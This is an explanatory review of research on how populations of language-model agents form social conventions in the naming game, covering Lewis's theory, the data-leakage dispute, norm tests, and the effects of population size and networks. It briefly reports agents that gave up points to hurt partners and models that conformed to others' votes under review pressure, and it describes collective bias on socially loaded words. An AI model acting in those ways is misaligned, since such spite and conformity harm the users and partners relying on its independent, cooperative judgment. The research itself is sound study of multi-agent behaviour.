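# Group interaction, unequal roles, conflicting interests and power in models of how AI agents form social conventions

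## Social conventions and the game used to study them in AI agents

A social convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another pattern could have served as well. Drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain. Some groups greet with a handshake, others with a bow or a kiss on the cheek. A shopkeeper accepts coins because he expects other shopkeepers to accept them, and most words mean what they do only because the people around us use them that way.

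Few of these patterns began with an agreement. It is hard to imagine language beginning that way, since people would already need a language to make the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this objection through Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine. Philosophers and game theorists were the first to study how a group settles on one pattern when several would do and nobody is in charge. More recently, researchers have studied this in populations of AI agents, each a program whose choices a large language model generates from a text prompt. They usually use the naming game, in which agents meet repeatedly, propose names for something, and adjust after each success or failure. The whole population may eventually share one name.

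### Lewis's account of convention

David Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis turned that idea into an exact theory using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His account is still arguably the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

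Lewis started from coordination problems. Suppose two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together. They can go to Luigi's or Fabio's and do not mind which, but they cannot talk beforehand. In each cell of the payoff table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both friends go to Luigi's and one where both go to Fabio's. The payoffs favour neither, so A and B cannot work out from the table where to go. Each has to guess where the other will go.

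Lewis defined a coordination equilibrium as an outcome in which no player would be better off if any one player, themselves or another, had acted differently. This is slightly stricter than an ordinary equilibrium. A coordination problem, in his sense, has at least two such equilibria, and in each of them a player who deviates alone does strictly worse.

With these payoffs, A should go to Luigi's whenever the chance of finding B there is above one half. The threshold is higher for some other payoffs, and Lewis constructed cases in which a player should join in only if more than 90% confident that the other will too.

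Such confidence can come from an explicit agreement or from salience, meaning that one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who could not communicate still did much better than chance at picking the same option. The important source for conventions is precedent. If the friends met at Luigi's last week, each has some reason to expect the other there again. Each success adds a precedent, which strengthens the expectation that leads to the next success. People do not need to share precedents. Someone who has driven around the United States and seen people drive only on the right can infer that an oncoming stranger has seen much the same, though the two have never seen the same cars.

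Lewis's fuller definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has five clauses. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants general conformity, provided that all but at most one person conform;
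5. some alternative regularity exists, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want to see followed on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition. Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention, such as sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, can survive when few people follow it, and that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated people who believed theirs was the only possible language would still speak it by convention. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore rejected the requirement of common knowledge. That last objection matters most for AI agents, because the agents in the best-known experiment receive no information about a population. Whatever they form cannot rest on knowledge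 of what everyone in the population knows.

In other respects Lewis's notion is wider than the dinner example suggests. Eight of his eleven sample problems involve more than two people, such as drivers on a road or guests dressing for a party. He also allowed a convention to prescribe different actions to different people. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back while the other person waits. Lewis also let people care somewhat about which equilibrium they reach, provided that their common interest predominates. In his illustration, the two players' payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within an outcome, while payoffs in different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5. The third clause of his definition excludes stronger disagreement.

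### The classic naming game

The naming game grew out of work by the AI researcher Luc Steels in the 1990s. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) compares it to a Lewis signalling game in which agents adapt their behaviour instead of making decisions based on common knowledge. Each agent keeps a list of words and changes it after each encounter, without reasoning about the other agents.

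Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, set out the now standard rule in 2006. There is one object to name, and every agent begins with an empty list. An encounter then goes like this:

1. The program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker utters a word picked at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
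3. If the hearer already has that word, the encounter is a success, and both agents delete every other word they hold.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the encounter is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

In a group of three agents, the first invents "wabo" and says it to the second, who adds it. The third invents "tiku" and says it to the second, who now has both words. The second then speaks to the first and happens to pick "wabo". The first knows the word, so both keep only "wabo", and only the third agent still has "tiku". "Tiku" disappears once the third agent has heard "wabo" and then either hears it again or uses it successfully.

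Agreement is certain in the long run. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to every other agent and use the same word each time. The first meeting ensures that the other agent knows the word, and the second deletes all other words, so this sequence ends in full agreement. A sequence with a fixed positive chance of occurring will eventually occur. After that nothing changes, because no agent has another word to use.

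Baronchelli and colleagues estimated how long agreement takes by balancing gains and losses of words. Suppose each of *N* agents holds *k* words on average when the total number of words held across the population is at its peak. About *N*/2 different words are in circulation, so the hearer has a roughly 2*k*/*N* chance of knowing the spoken word. A failure, by far the more common result at this stage, adds one word to the total. A success removes about 2*k*, since both agents clear their lists. Gains and losses cancel when (2*k*/*N*) × 2*k* is about 1, which makes *k* proportional to the square root of *N*. In their simulations, the number of encounters needed for full agreement grew roughly as *N* to the power 3/2. Each agent therefore needs about twice as many encounters when the population is four times as large.

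The simulations also showed three stages. At first, agents invent and collect words, and hardly any encounter succeeds. Then their lists begin to overlap. Finally, one word, determined by chance, takes over quite suddenly, and this change is steeper in larger populations.

This game has no points, and the agents have no preferences among the words. Speaker and hearer are different roles, but the program reassigns them at every encounter, so no agent keeps one for long. The 2006 paper calls the agents "peers".

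In a version with only two words and a large population, Baronchelli explains, the more popular word's lead grows at a rate proportional to the size of that lead, so the larger faction always wins. Any small, systematic push towards one of the words can therefore decide the outcome.

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) kept the classic rule and gave only the hearer's check to a language model. They tested three small open models in populations of up to 150 agents. The model received the hearer's list and the spoken word, and had to answer yes or no to whether the word should be added to the list. At the highest randomness setting, one model, Phi-3, answered no for about 70% of the words already on the list, yet its populations converged. At the lowest setting, its populations still had about seven competing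 words after 90,000 encounters. The question's wording may partly explain the "no" answers, since "no" is a sensible answer when the word is already on the list. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other phrasings could shift the models' error rates, but they did not test them systematically.

### The version with language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) changed the game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Their standard population has 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and the names they choose from are ten letters of the alphabet. At each step, the program draws two agents at random. Each receives a prompt with the rules, the ten letters in shuffled order, and a record of both players' choices and the points from its own last five encounters. The two agents choose at the same time. If the letters match, each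 agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The program then adds the encounter to both agents' records, dropping the oldest entry from any record that is already full.

So the game no longer has a speaker or hearer, agents cannot invent words, and a memory of recent encounters replaces the list. The memory corresponds fairly well to Lewis's precedents, since each agent has its own small sample of past cases. With two names, the payoffs have the same structure as in the dinner example. The penalty is the same however a mismatch happens, so the best choice is still the name the partner is more likely to use.

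The prompt doesn't mention a population. In the example that Ashery and colleagues print, Player 1 is in a "partnership game" of 100 rounds with a single Player 2, and the goal is to collect as many points as possible given how the other player behaves. In fact the partner keeps changing, so the prompt presents encounters with up to five different agents as the history of one partner. This makes the result more striking in one way, because neither the instructions nor the points reward agreement across the population. It also means that the agent's expectations, if the word applies, are about one fictitious partner, whereas the expectations in Lewis's account are about the members of a group.

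To check whether the models understood the game, Ashery and colleagues replayed encounters and asked the models about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, except with Llama 2, which did worse because it was poor at counting. The researchers also report that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to lower the partner's score, even though the payoffs gave them no reason to.

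Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. A round is a unit of time for the whole population. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, counts one round as *N* encounters among *N* agents. If the earlier study used the same unit, 15 rounds come to about 30 encounters per agent. In further tests, Llama 3 populations also reached agreement with 200 agents and with all 26 letters available.

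**Collective bias.** Some letters won more often than others, though equivalent letters should win about equally often. Individual preferences explain part of this. Given the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly pick "A", so their populations settle on "A". But populations also favoured particular letters where single agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they studied it with just two names, Q and M. In all four models, agents with an empty memory chose between the two almost evenly, but populations settled on one more often than the other, as the second column of figures shows.

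| Model | Single agents choosing M | Populations settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

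The effect is beyond reasonable doubt for the three Llama models. It is much less clear for Claude, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

In Llama 3.1 agents, the bias appears after the first choice, as Ashery and colleagues found by following the agents through their first three encounters. After a match, an agent almost always repeated the winning name (99.4% of the time), and after a mismatch it almost always switched (97.3%). Up to this point the agents treated the two names, M and Q, alike. The difference appeared in agents that had failed to match twice. An agent that first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.85. In the mirror-image case, the agent chose Q with probability only 0.45, whereas an unbiased agent would have given the same figure in both cases. By the third encounter the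 overall probability of choosing M had risen to 0.56, which makes matches on M more frequent, and agents tend to repeat a name that has matched. A test on a single agent without memory cannot detect this preference because it appears only after certain histories. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to be the cause. The version of Llama 3.1 without it was tested on two random strings and had no initial preference between them, but it favored one by the second encounter.

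**Committed minorities.** The last experiments tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. The researchers started with a population in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The whole population switched when the number of added agents exceeded a critical value. Below that value, the ordinary agents kept to the old convention or wavered.

Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. Passaro and colleagues compare this with 25% in experiments with human groups and 10% to 40% in theoretical models. The two ends of the range measure different things, since 2% was enough to dislodge the less favoured name in Llama 3, while 67% was needed to dislodge the more favoured name in Llama 2. Llama 2 also needed 46% to dislodge the less favoured name, so its agents seem to resist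 change in general. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q drifted to M with no committed agents. In Claude, where the collective bias was weakest, the share was the same for both names. Llama 3 was also tested under different conditions, with 48 agents, a memory of three encounters and only three runs per test, compared with 24 agents, a memory of five and ten runs for the other models.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may well have different preferences and thresholds, so the percentages should be read as historical results. But later studies have adopted the design with small changes.

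### Four assumptions of the game

Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the model, the prompt and the available names, and that letters of the alphabet lack the significance of real social norms. They also note that every agent can meet every other, which is rare outside the laboratory. They leave encounters among more than two agents to future work and suggest using game theory to study unequal payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the outcome follows largely from the reward for matching, and later work has found that the winning name can depend on population size.

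The list of future work does not include fixed roles or unequal power, although networks in which some agents have more contacts than others would introduce a form of power. Power is absent partly by definition, because research in this tradition looks for "spontaneous" agreement, which Baronchelli contrasts with agreement produced by authorities, leaders or broadcasters. The committed agents are a partial exception because they can impose a name on everyone else. But they do this only by never changing their choice, and they have no control over anyone's payoffs.

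| Assumption in the game | What real conventions often show | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two parties meet at a time | Many people have to fit their behaviour together at once | Guests decide what to wear to the same party |
| Both parties get identical payoffs | Everyone gains from agreement, but people disagree about which option is best | Two friends want to dine together, and each prefers a different restaurant |
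| Positions are interchangeable | The convention gives different actions to people in different roles | After a dropped call, the original caller rings back and the other person waits |
| All have equal power | Some people can move the outcome towards what they prefer | An employer picks the working language, and staff who would prefer another adapt |

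## How far the built-in reward decides the result

The language-model agents in the naming game gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch, and they end up matching. Before adding groups, unequal roles or conflicting interests to this game, it helps to know how much of that result the experimenters built in and how much comes from the models' training.

### The data-leakage dispute

Soon after the experiment was published, the social scientists Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections to it in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025).

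Barrie and Törnberg object that a line in the experiment's code applies the deletion rule of the classic naming game. After two agents agree on a word, this rule deletes every other word from their memories. If they are right, it is trivial that a model then picks the agreed word.

A few weeks later, the original researchers replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defended the rule as a standard part of the game and argued that it explains less than it seems to. When one pair agrees on a word, another pair has probably agreed on a different one, and the more firmly both pairs stick to their choices, the harder it is for the whole population to agree. Deletion also applies equally to all words, so it cannot explain why populations favour some of them.

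The published description of the experiment weakens the objection further. Ashery and colleagues state the deletion rule only for the theoretical model they use as a comparison. The record shown to the language-model agents includes their failures. The results for Llama 3.1 include agents whose record shows a failure followed by a match, which would be impossible if each success deleted the earlier entries.

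Agents can also learn to match without any deletion. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used the same payoffs and gave agents a plain record of their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each of the 16 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, could meet only three neighbours. By the end of the 432 runs, neighbours matched in 85% to almost 100% of encounters, depending on the memory length and the type of network. But different neighbourhoods often settled on different letters and kept them, especially in the more clustered networks. So the reward accounts well for agreement between partners, but much less well for whether a whole population ends up with one convention.

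The other objection, data leakage, is harder to answer. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of coordination games, so the agents may be reproducing what was in that data. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They predicted the ending less reliably, though many got it right. An observer who sees only the agents' choices cannot tell recall from a newly formed convention, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in the paper's title.

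Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. They would accept a completely new game as a test, but only if it also captured some human behaviour worth studying. Without such a game, they see no solution except strict control over the training data.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers describe a game between two players. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the game involved one other player or a population, and every answer was one player. Most research on the naming game concerns populations, so a model recalling this research should have answered "a population". If agents rigidly followed the advice to keep repeating the first name that works, different pairs would get stuck on different names.

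Knowing a sensible reply to one partner is not enough to explain rapid agreement across a population. Suppose there are two names, Q and M, and every agent repeats its name after a match and switches after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 agents almost always do in their second encounter. A match changes nothing, and after a mismatch the two agents swap names, so the number of agents on each name stays the same. A population with 13 agents on M and 11 on Q would keep that split forever. Occasional lapses would break the deadlock, but only slowly. Much probably depends on how agents handle longer, mixed histories, where Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 treated Q and M differently.

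Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents following a memorised script would have kept an established name, but committed minorities overturned it, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without outside pressure. They concede that contamination is a real problem and may rule out some experiments, such as those using the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses; after a refusal, neither normally gets anything. In informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to published research.

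Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, later tested both games on twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the naming game, the first results looked like recall. With five of the models, the agents matched in each of the first twenty encounters, always on the first name in a list of ten. But all agents had seen the list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled it separately for each agent, the same five models needed 75 to 129 encounters to form a convention, up from 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The winning name did not change. These agents apparently share a preference for a name before they meet, and their interactions then turn it into a convention. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, so their results do not have this flaw.

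Bin Tareaf also asked each model whether it recognised the experiments. The answers did not predict how the models behaved in any of the games. This weakens the evidence from Barrie and Törnberg's questions, because a model may recognise a game without that affecting how it plays.

In the ultimatum game, however, Qwen3-32B showed something close to recall. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing an offer earned 40 points, which meant a player gained by refusing anything lower. The model refused offers of up to 30 points out of 100 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to that of people, who are usually reported to refuse offers below about a third. Leakage is more plausible here than in the naming game, because the ultimatum game has a famous human result to copy, whereas a model could not have learned from any published experiment whether Q or M ought to win.

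Rewarding mismatches in the naming game should test the role of the payoffs most directly. Bin Tareaf ran such a version and reports that the finding "is not reversed". If agents kept matching when it lost them points, the reward would explain very little. But the main article gives no match rates for this version, so the result is hard to interpret.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "emergent" means. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it spreads through a population from purely local incentives, without a central authority. By that definition, the experiment succeeded even if every agent identified the task as a coordination game. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether the models organise themselves as human populations do, which the experiment does not settle. Flint Ashery and colleagues say it is difficult to test conclusively whether a model takes a prompt literally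 or adds assumptions from its training.

A simple rule may be enough to explain the agents' choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule called fictitious play predicted them well. Under this rule, a name's value is 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*), or 150*b* − 50, where *b* is the share of remembered encounters in which a partner chose that name. The agent therefore picks the name its partners have used most often. This rule fitted better than one based on the points the agent itself had earned from each name. But a model could have learned such a rule from a textbook or worked it out from the prompt, and the fit would be the same in both cases.

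### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge set the question of origins aside at first and ask whether the shared name is a norm at all. They adapt a framework from research on animals, since a definition based on human psychology would find norms in AI agents only where the agents resemble people. Their definition has three parts:

1. There is a regularity in how the members of a group behave.
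2. The group maintains it socially. This requires that members can affect one another, that they have a stake (something they act as if they care about), and that they have the means to affect each other's stakes through reward or punishment.
3. Several outcomes are possible, so that similar groups in similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape meet the first condition but not the second, because the landscape alone explains the pattern. High-speed trading firms meet the first two. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so they all invest in speed, but every market designed this way ends in the same race towards the highest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, in which agents influence each other but the structure of their interaction fixes the result. They contrast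 it with pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high and punish undercutting. Those algorithms arrived at different prices over 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Each part of the definition has a matching test. The first is whether behaviour becomes more alike over time. It does in the naming game, since the agents start with ten letters and end with one.

In the second test, the experimenter stops agents from affecting each other's stakes and checks whether the pattern disappears. In the naming game, that could mean giving an agent the same points whatever its partner chooses. Ashery and colleagues did not run such a version. Anagnou and Salge accept the condition as met because the agents meet, are prompted to want points, and can each change the other's score by 150 points through their choice.

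That is a reasonable reading of the design, but it still needs to be tested, and some populations might fail the test. Llama 3 agents, for example, prefer "A" before they have met anyone and might well keep choosing it without a reward. The same concern applies to Bin Tareaf's five models in the version with the unshuffled list, where agents matched from the first encounter.

The third test is to run the game many times under similar conditions and see whether it ends differently. With ten letters it does, so Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared name is a norm, though they call the result on this test weak because populations strongly favour certain letters. In the version with only Q and M, Claude populations passed, settling sometimes on M and sometimes on Q, while Llama 3 populations failed because they always chose M. A Llama 3 population that starts in full agreement on Q will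 stay there if undisturbed, but Anagnou and Salge do not count this outcome because Llama 3 populations never reach it from an ordinary start.

Larger populations weaken this conclusion further. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Under the third test, the shared word in populations above that size is social scaffolding and no longer a norm.

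The winning word may still be a convention in Lewis's sense, because the losing word can count as an alternative even if no population ever arrives at it. But in large populations, chance and history no longer affect which word wins, so anyone who knows the model and the two words can predict the winner.

### Stakes in the prompt and stakes from training

Even where the shared name passes all three tests, Anagnou and Salge think the experiment leaves out what matters most for AI agents in real use. The experimenters wrote a reward for matching into the prompt, and game theorists already knew that such a reward can produce conventions. The experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form for reasons of their own.

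Anagnou and Salge define an agent as having a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They distinguish two sources of stakes. A context-level stake, like the points in the naming game, exists only while the relevant text is in the model's context. An emulated stake comes from training and carries over from one prompt to the next. For example, a model may act as if agreement with others mattered to it because it has learned from the writing of people to whom agreement did matter.

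They give the example of an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. It is instructed to "get a good deal", and it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score. How the agent weighs a lower price against a pleasant negotiation depends on its training and the wording of its instructions. If many such agents deal with each other, they may develop shared habits about opening offers or concessions, but researchers would have no payoff table from which to predict those habits.

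An experiment by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge discuss, gives some evidence for emulated stakes. Each model voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after hearing others argue for the opposite side. Models sided with the others more often when their name was on the ballot, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models conformed in this way, although they could not gain points by doing so.

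The two kinds of stake are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest. Anagnou and Salge expect stakes in the prompt to have largely predictable effects, but a score in a prompt matters only if training has produced a model that acts on it. Some agents in the original experiment gave up points to hurt their partner. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. By Anagnou and Salge's behavioural standard, that model had no stake in the points. So the built-in reward cannot fully explain the result, even in a game with explicit scores, and researchers have to check that the agents respond to it.

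### Which features need a different game

Dropping some of the naming game's four assumptions requires more rebuilding than dropping others. In game theory, a game specifies who plays, what each player can do, in what order they act, what they know when they act, and what each receives at the end. The payoff table covers only the last of these. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) similarly separates changes to the payoffs from changes to the rest of the game. It first examines how agents react to new incentives in a fixed game, then moves to a different game with three players and a shared fund.

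| Feature | New payoffs enough? | What the researcher has to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict of interest | Yes | The points that each agent receives for each shared option |
| Power from a better outside option | Yes | The points that one agent receives if the two do not agree |
| Different actions for different roles | Partly | The points, and a signal that tells agents which role they have |
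| Group encounters | No | The number of players and the rule for what counts as success |
| Order of moves | No | Who chooses first, and whether the others see that choice |
| Private information | No | What each agent knows about the others |
| Right to punish | No | An extra move after the first choices |

In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), both agents gain from agreeing on option A, but one gets 3 points and the other 2. The alternative is a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other no reason to change strategy. The agents then often choose different options, and each averages only 1.2 points.

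New payoffs can also create some forms of power. Suppose an agent receives 100 points for agreement on its favourite name and 50 for agreement on the other. If it loses 50 points for a mismatch, it should insist on its favourite when it sees more than a 40% chance that its partner will choose the same name. If it instead receives 40 points for a mismatch, a chance of about 14% is enough. A good outside option, meaning what an agent receives without agreement, thus makes it rational to hold out for longer. Language-model agents may not do so, however. When Bin Tareaf gave models 40 points instead of 0 for refusing an offer, only one of the twelve refused the offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

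**Changes to the game.** The order of moves can decide who benefits even if every payoff stays the same. Suppose the agents in the example above can also agree on option B, which pays 2 points to the agent that prefers A and 3 to the other, and that a mismatch pays nothing. If the agent that prefers A chooses first and the other sees its choice, the other does best to follow, and the first agent gets 3 points. If the order is reversed, they end up with B.

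Private information has a similar effect, because an agent that does not know its partner's preferences cannot use its own payoffs to work out what the partner is likely to do. A payoff table for two players also does not cover a third, so a researcher who adds one must define new payoffs and decide whether two matching choices out of three count as a success.

Punishment can be built into the reward or left to the agents. An automatic penalty is part of the payoff, like the 50 points that agents lose for a mismatch in the naming game. When agents can choose to punish, the effect depends on whether they do and how others react. Bin Tareaf gave groups of four agents a shared fund and let each agent give up 1 point to take 3 away from another. In the human experiment used for comparison, this option raised contributions. It lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf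 could compare, and two other models never used it.

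## Interactions among more than two agents

In the naming game, a convention can spread through 200 language-model agents even though each encounter involves only two of them. Researchers often call the whole population a "group", which makes this easy to miss. In an office of 200 people, the population size is 200, the network is the pattern of who deals with whom, and the interaction size of a six-person meeting is six. An encounter is multilateral only if its interaction size is greater than two. An experimenter can raise the population from 24 agents to 10,000, or rearrange all their contacts, and every encounter will still be between two agents.

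### More agents, still in pairs

Flint and colleagues (2026) use "group size" in their title, but they varied the population size. Calling a language model for every choice made by 10,000 agents would cost too much, so they replaced the model with a table of its choice probabilities.

As in the original experiment, agents remember up to five encounters. With two words to choose from, an encounter can go four ways, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers gave the model the usual prompt and read off the scores it assigned to the two words before picking one. If the scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the model picks the first word with probability

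e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)),

where *T* is the randomness setting. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability. These simulations agreed closely with populations that called the model directly.

Flint and colleagues made such tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, using eleven pairs of socially loaded words. With 24 agents, collective bias took three forms. For "American" and "Mexican", GPT-4o and Llama populations strengthened a preference single agents already had. For "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but populations favoured "African". For "straight" and "gay", single agents preferred "straight", but populations mostly settled on "gay". The classic naming game with biased agents can produce only the first of these results.

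The bias grew with population size. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. The outcome became fixed at only 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and at about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A small pilot can even show the wrong direction of bias. Llama populations reversed their agents' preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents, so a test with four would have missed the reversal.

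Chance matters less in a large population because random choices average out. If every agent makes its first choice by tossing a fair coin, the share choosing one word typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. In a small population, a word with such an early lead quickly fills most agents' memories, whereas in a large one the lead is too small to outweigh even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories.

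Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with one equation for each possible memory *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving memory *k*, and the double sum counts agents arriving at it. The equation is deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same end. For most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the winning word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on either word is stable but a population with empty memories moves towards the winning one. In the second case, the losing word could survive in a large population that already used it. But large Llama populations never agree on a word when the pair is "less"/"more"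 or "old"/"young".

All agents in a population ran on the same model, and any two could meet. When Flint and colleagues also had agents give each other short reasons for their choices, the bias still grew with population size.

### Who meets whom

Passaro and colleagues applied the same probability tables to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one network, every agent could meet every other. In another, each agent had exactly four partners. In two more, the number of partners varied from agent to agent, and one of these had hubs, agents with far more partners than the rest.

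Agreement usually took longer when agents had fewer contacts, up to twelve times as long, though often not for Llama. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" was one of the two exceptions. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four partners. An outcome that looks fixed in a large population may therefore hold for only one pattern of contacts.

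Keeping the same partners can also make agreement possible. Populations of 1,000 or more Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four permanent partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every encounter but kept the number of contacts the same, no run reached agreement, so the earlier agreement must have come from repeated contact with the same partners.

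The effect of memory also depends on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested 16-agent networks, some of which mixed agents widely while others kept them in clusters. They measured how many encounters it took for the number of surviving letters to stop falling. When they lengthened the agents' memory from two encounters to ten, this number rose from 419 to 615 in the well-mixed networks and fell from 926 to 190 in the clustered ones. A long memory preserves old mismatches in a well-mixed network, but in a cluster it mostly preserves matches with the same few partners. Settling faster did not give the clustered networks a common convention, because such networks tend to stay split between letters.

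Agents that linked different clusters matched less often than their neighbours, and a longer memory made this worse. They had as many partners as everyone else, but those partners used different letters. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both made the same choice as Gemini 2.0 Flash about 95% of the time.

A network also gives some agents more influence over an established convention. In Passaro and colleagues' network with hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. Even with random placement, tests in which everyone can meet may overstate how stable a convention is. In Phi-4 populations, overturning the favoured word took 29% committed agents when everyone could meet and 13% when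 each agent had four partners. In Llama populations, however, the share needed rose from 24% to 31%.

None of these networks includes group encounters. Three colleagues who message each other privately in pairs form a triangle in a network. If they talk in one room instead, each remark reaches two people at once, and some rule must determine when the group has agreed.

### Several hearers at once

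Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, extended the classic naming game to such encounters. The program picks a group and makes one member the speaker. The speaker says a word from its list, and all the others are hearers. Iacopini and colleagues considered two conditions for agreement:

- Under the unanimity rule, the group can agree only if every hearer already knows the word.
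- Under the union rule, one hearer who knows it is enough.

The agents then update their lists as in the pairwise game. Under the union rule, hearers keep only the agreed word, even if they had never heard it before.

Suppose each of four hearers knows the word with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All four know it with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, and at least one knows it with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. Agreement is therefore rare if every hearer must know the word, but almost certain if only one must. In a pair, the two rules are equivalent because there is only one hearer, who knows the word with probability 0.6.

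| Chance that a hearer knows the word | Agreement in a pair | Four hearers, unanimity | Four hearers, union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | more than 0.99 |

An intermediate rule gives an intermediate probability, such as 0.48 in the example when at least three of the four hearers must know the word.

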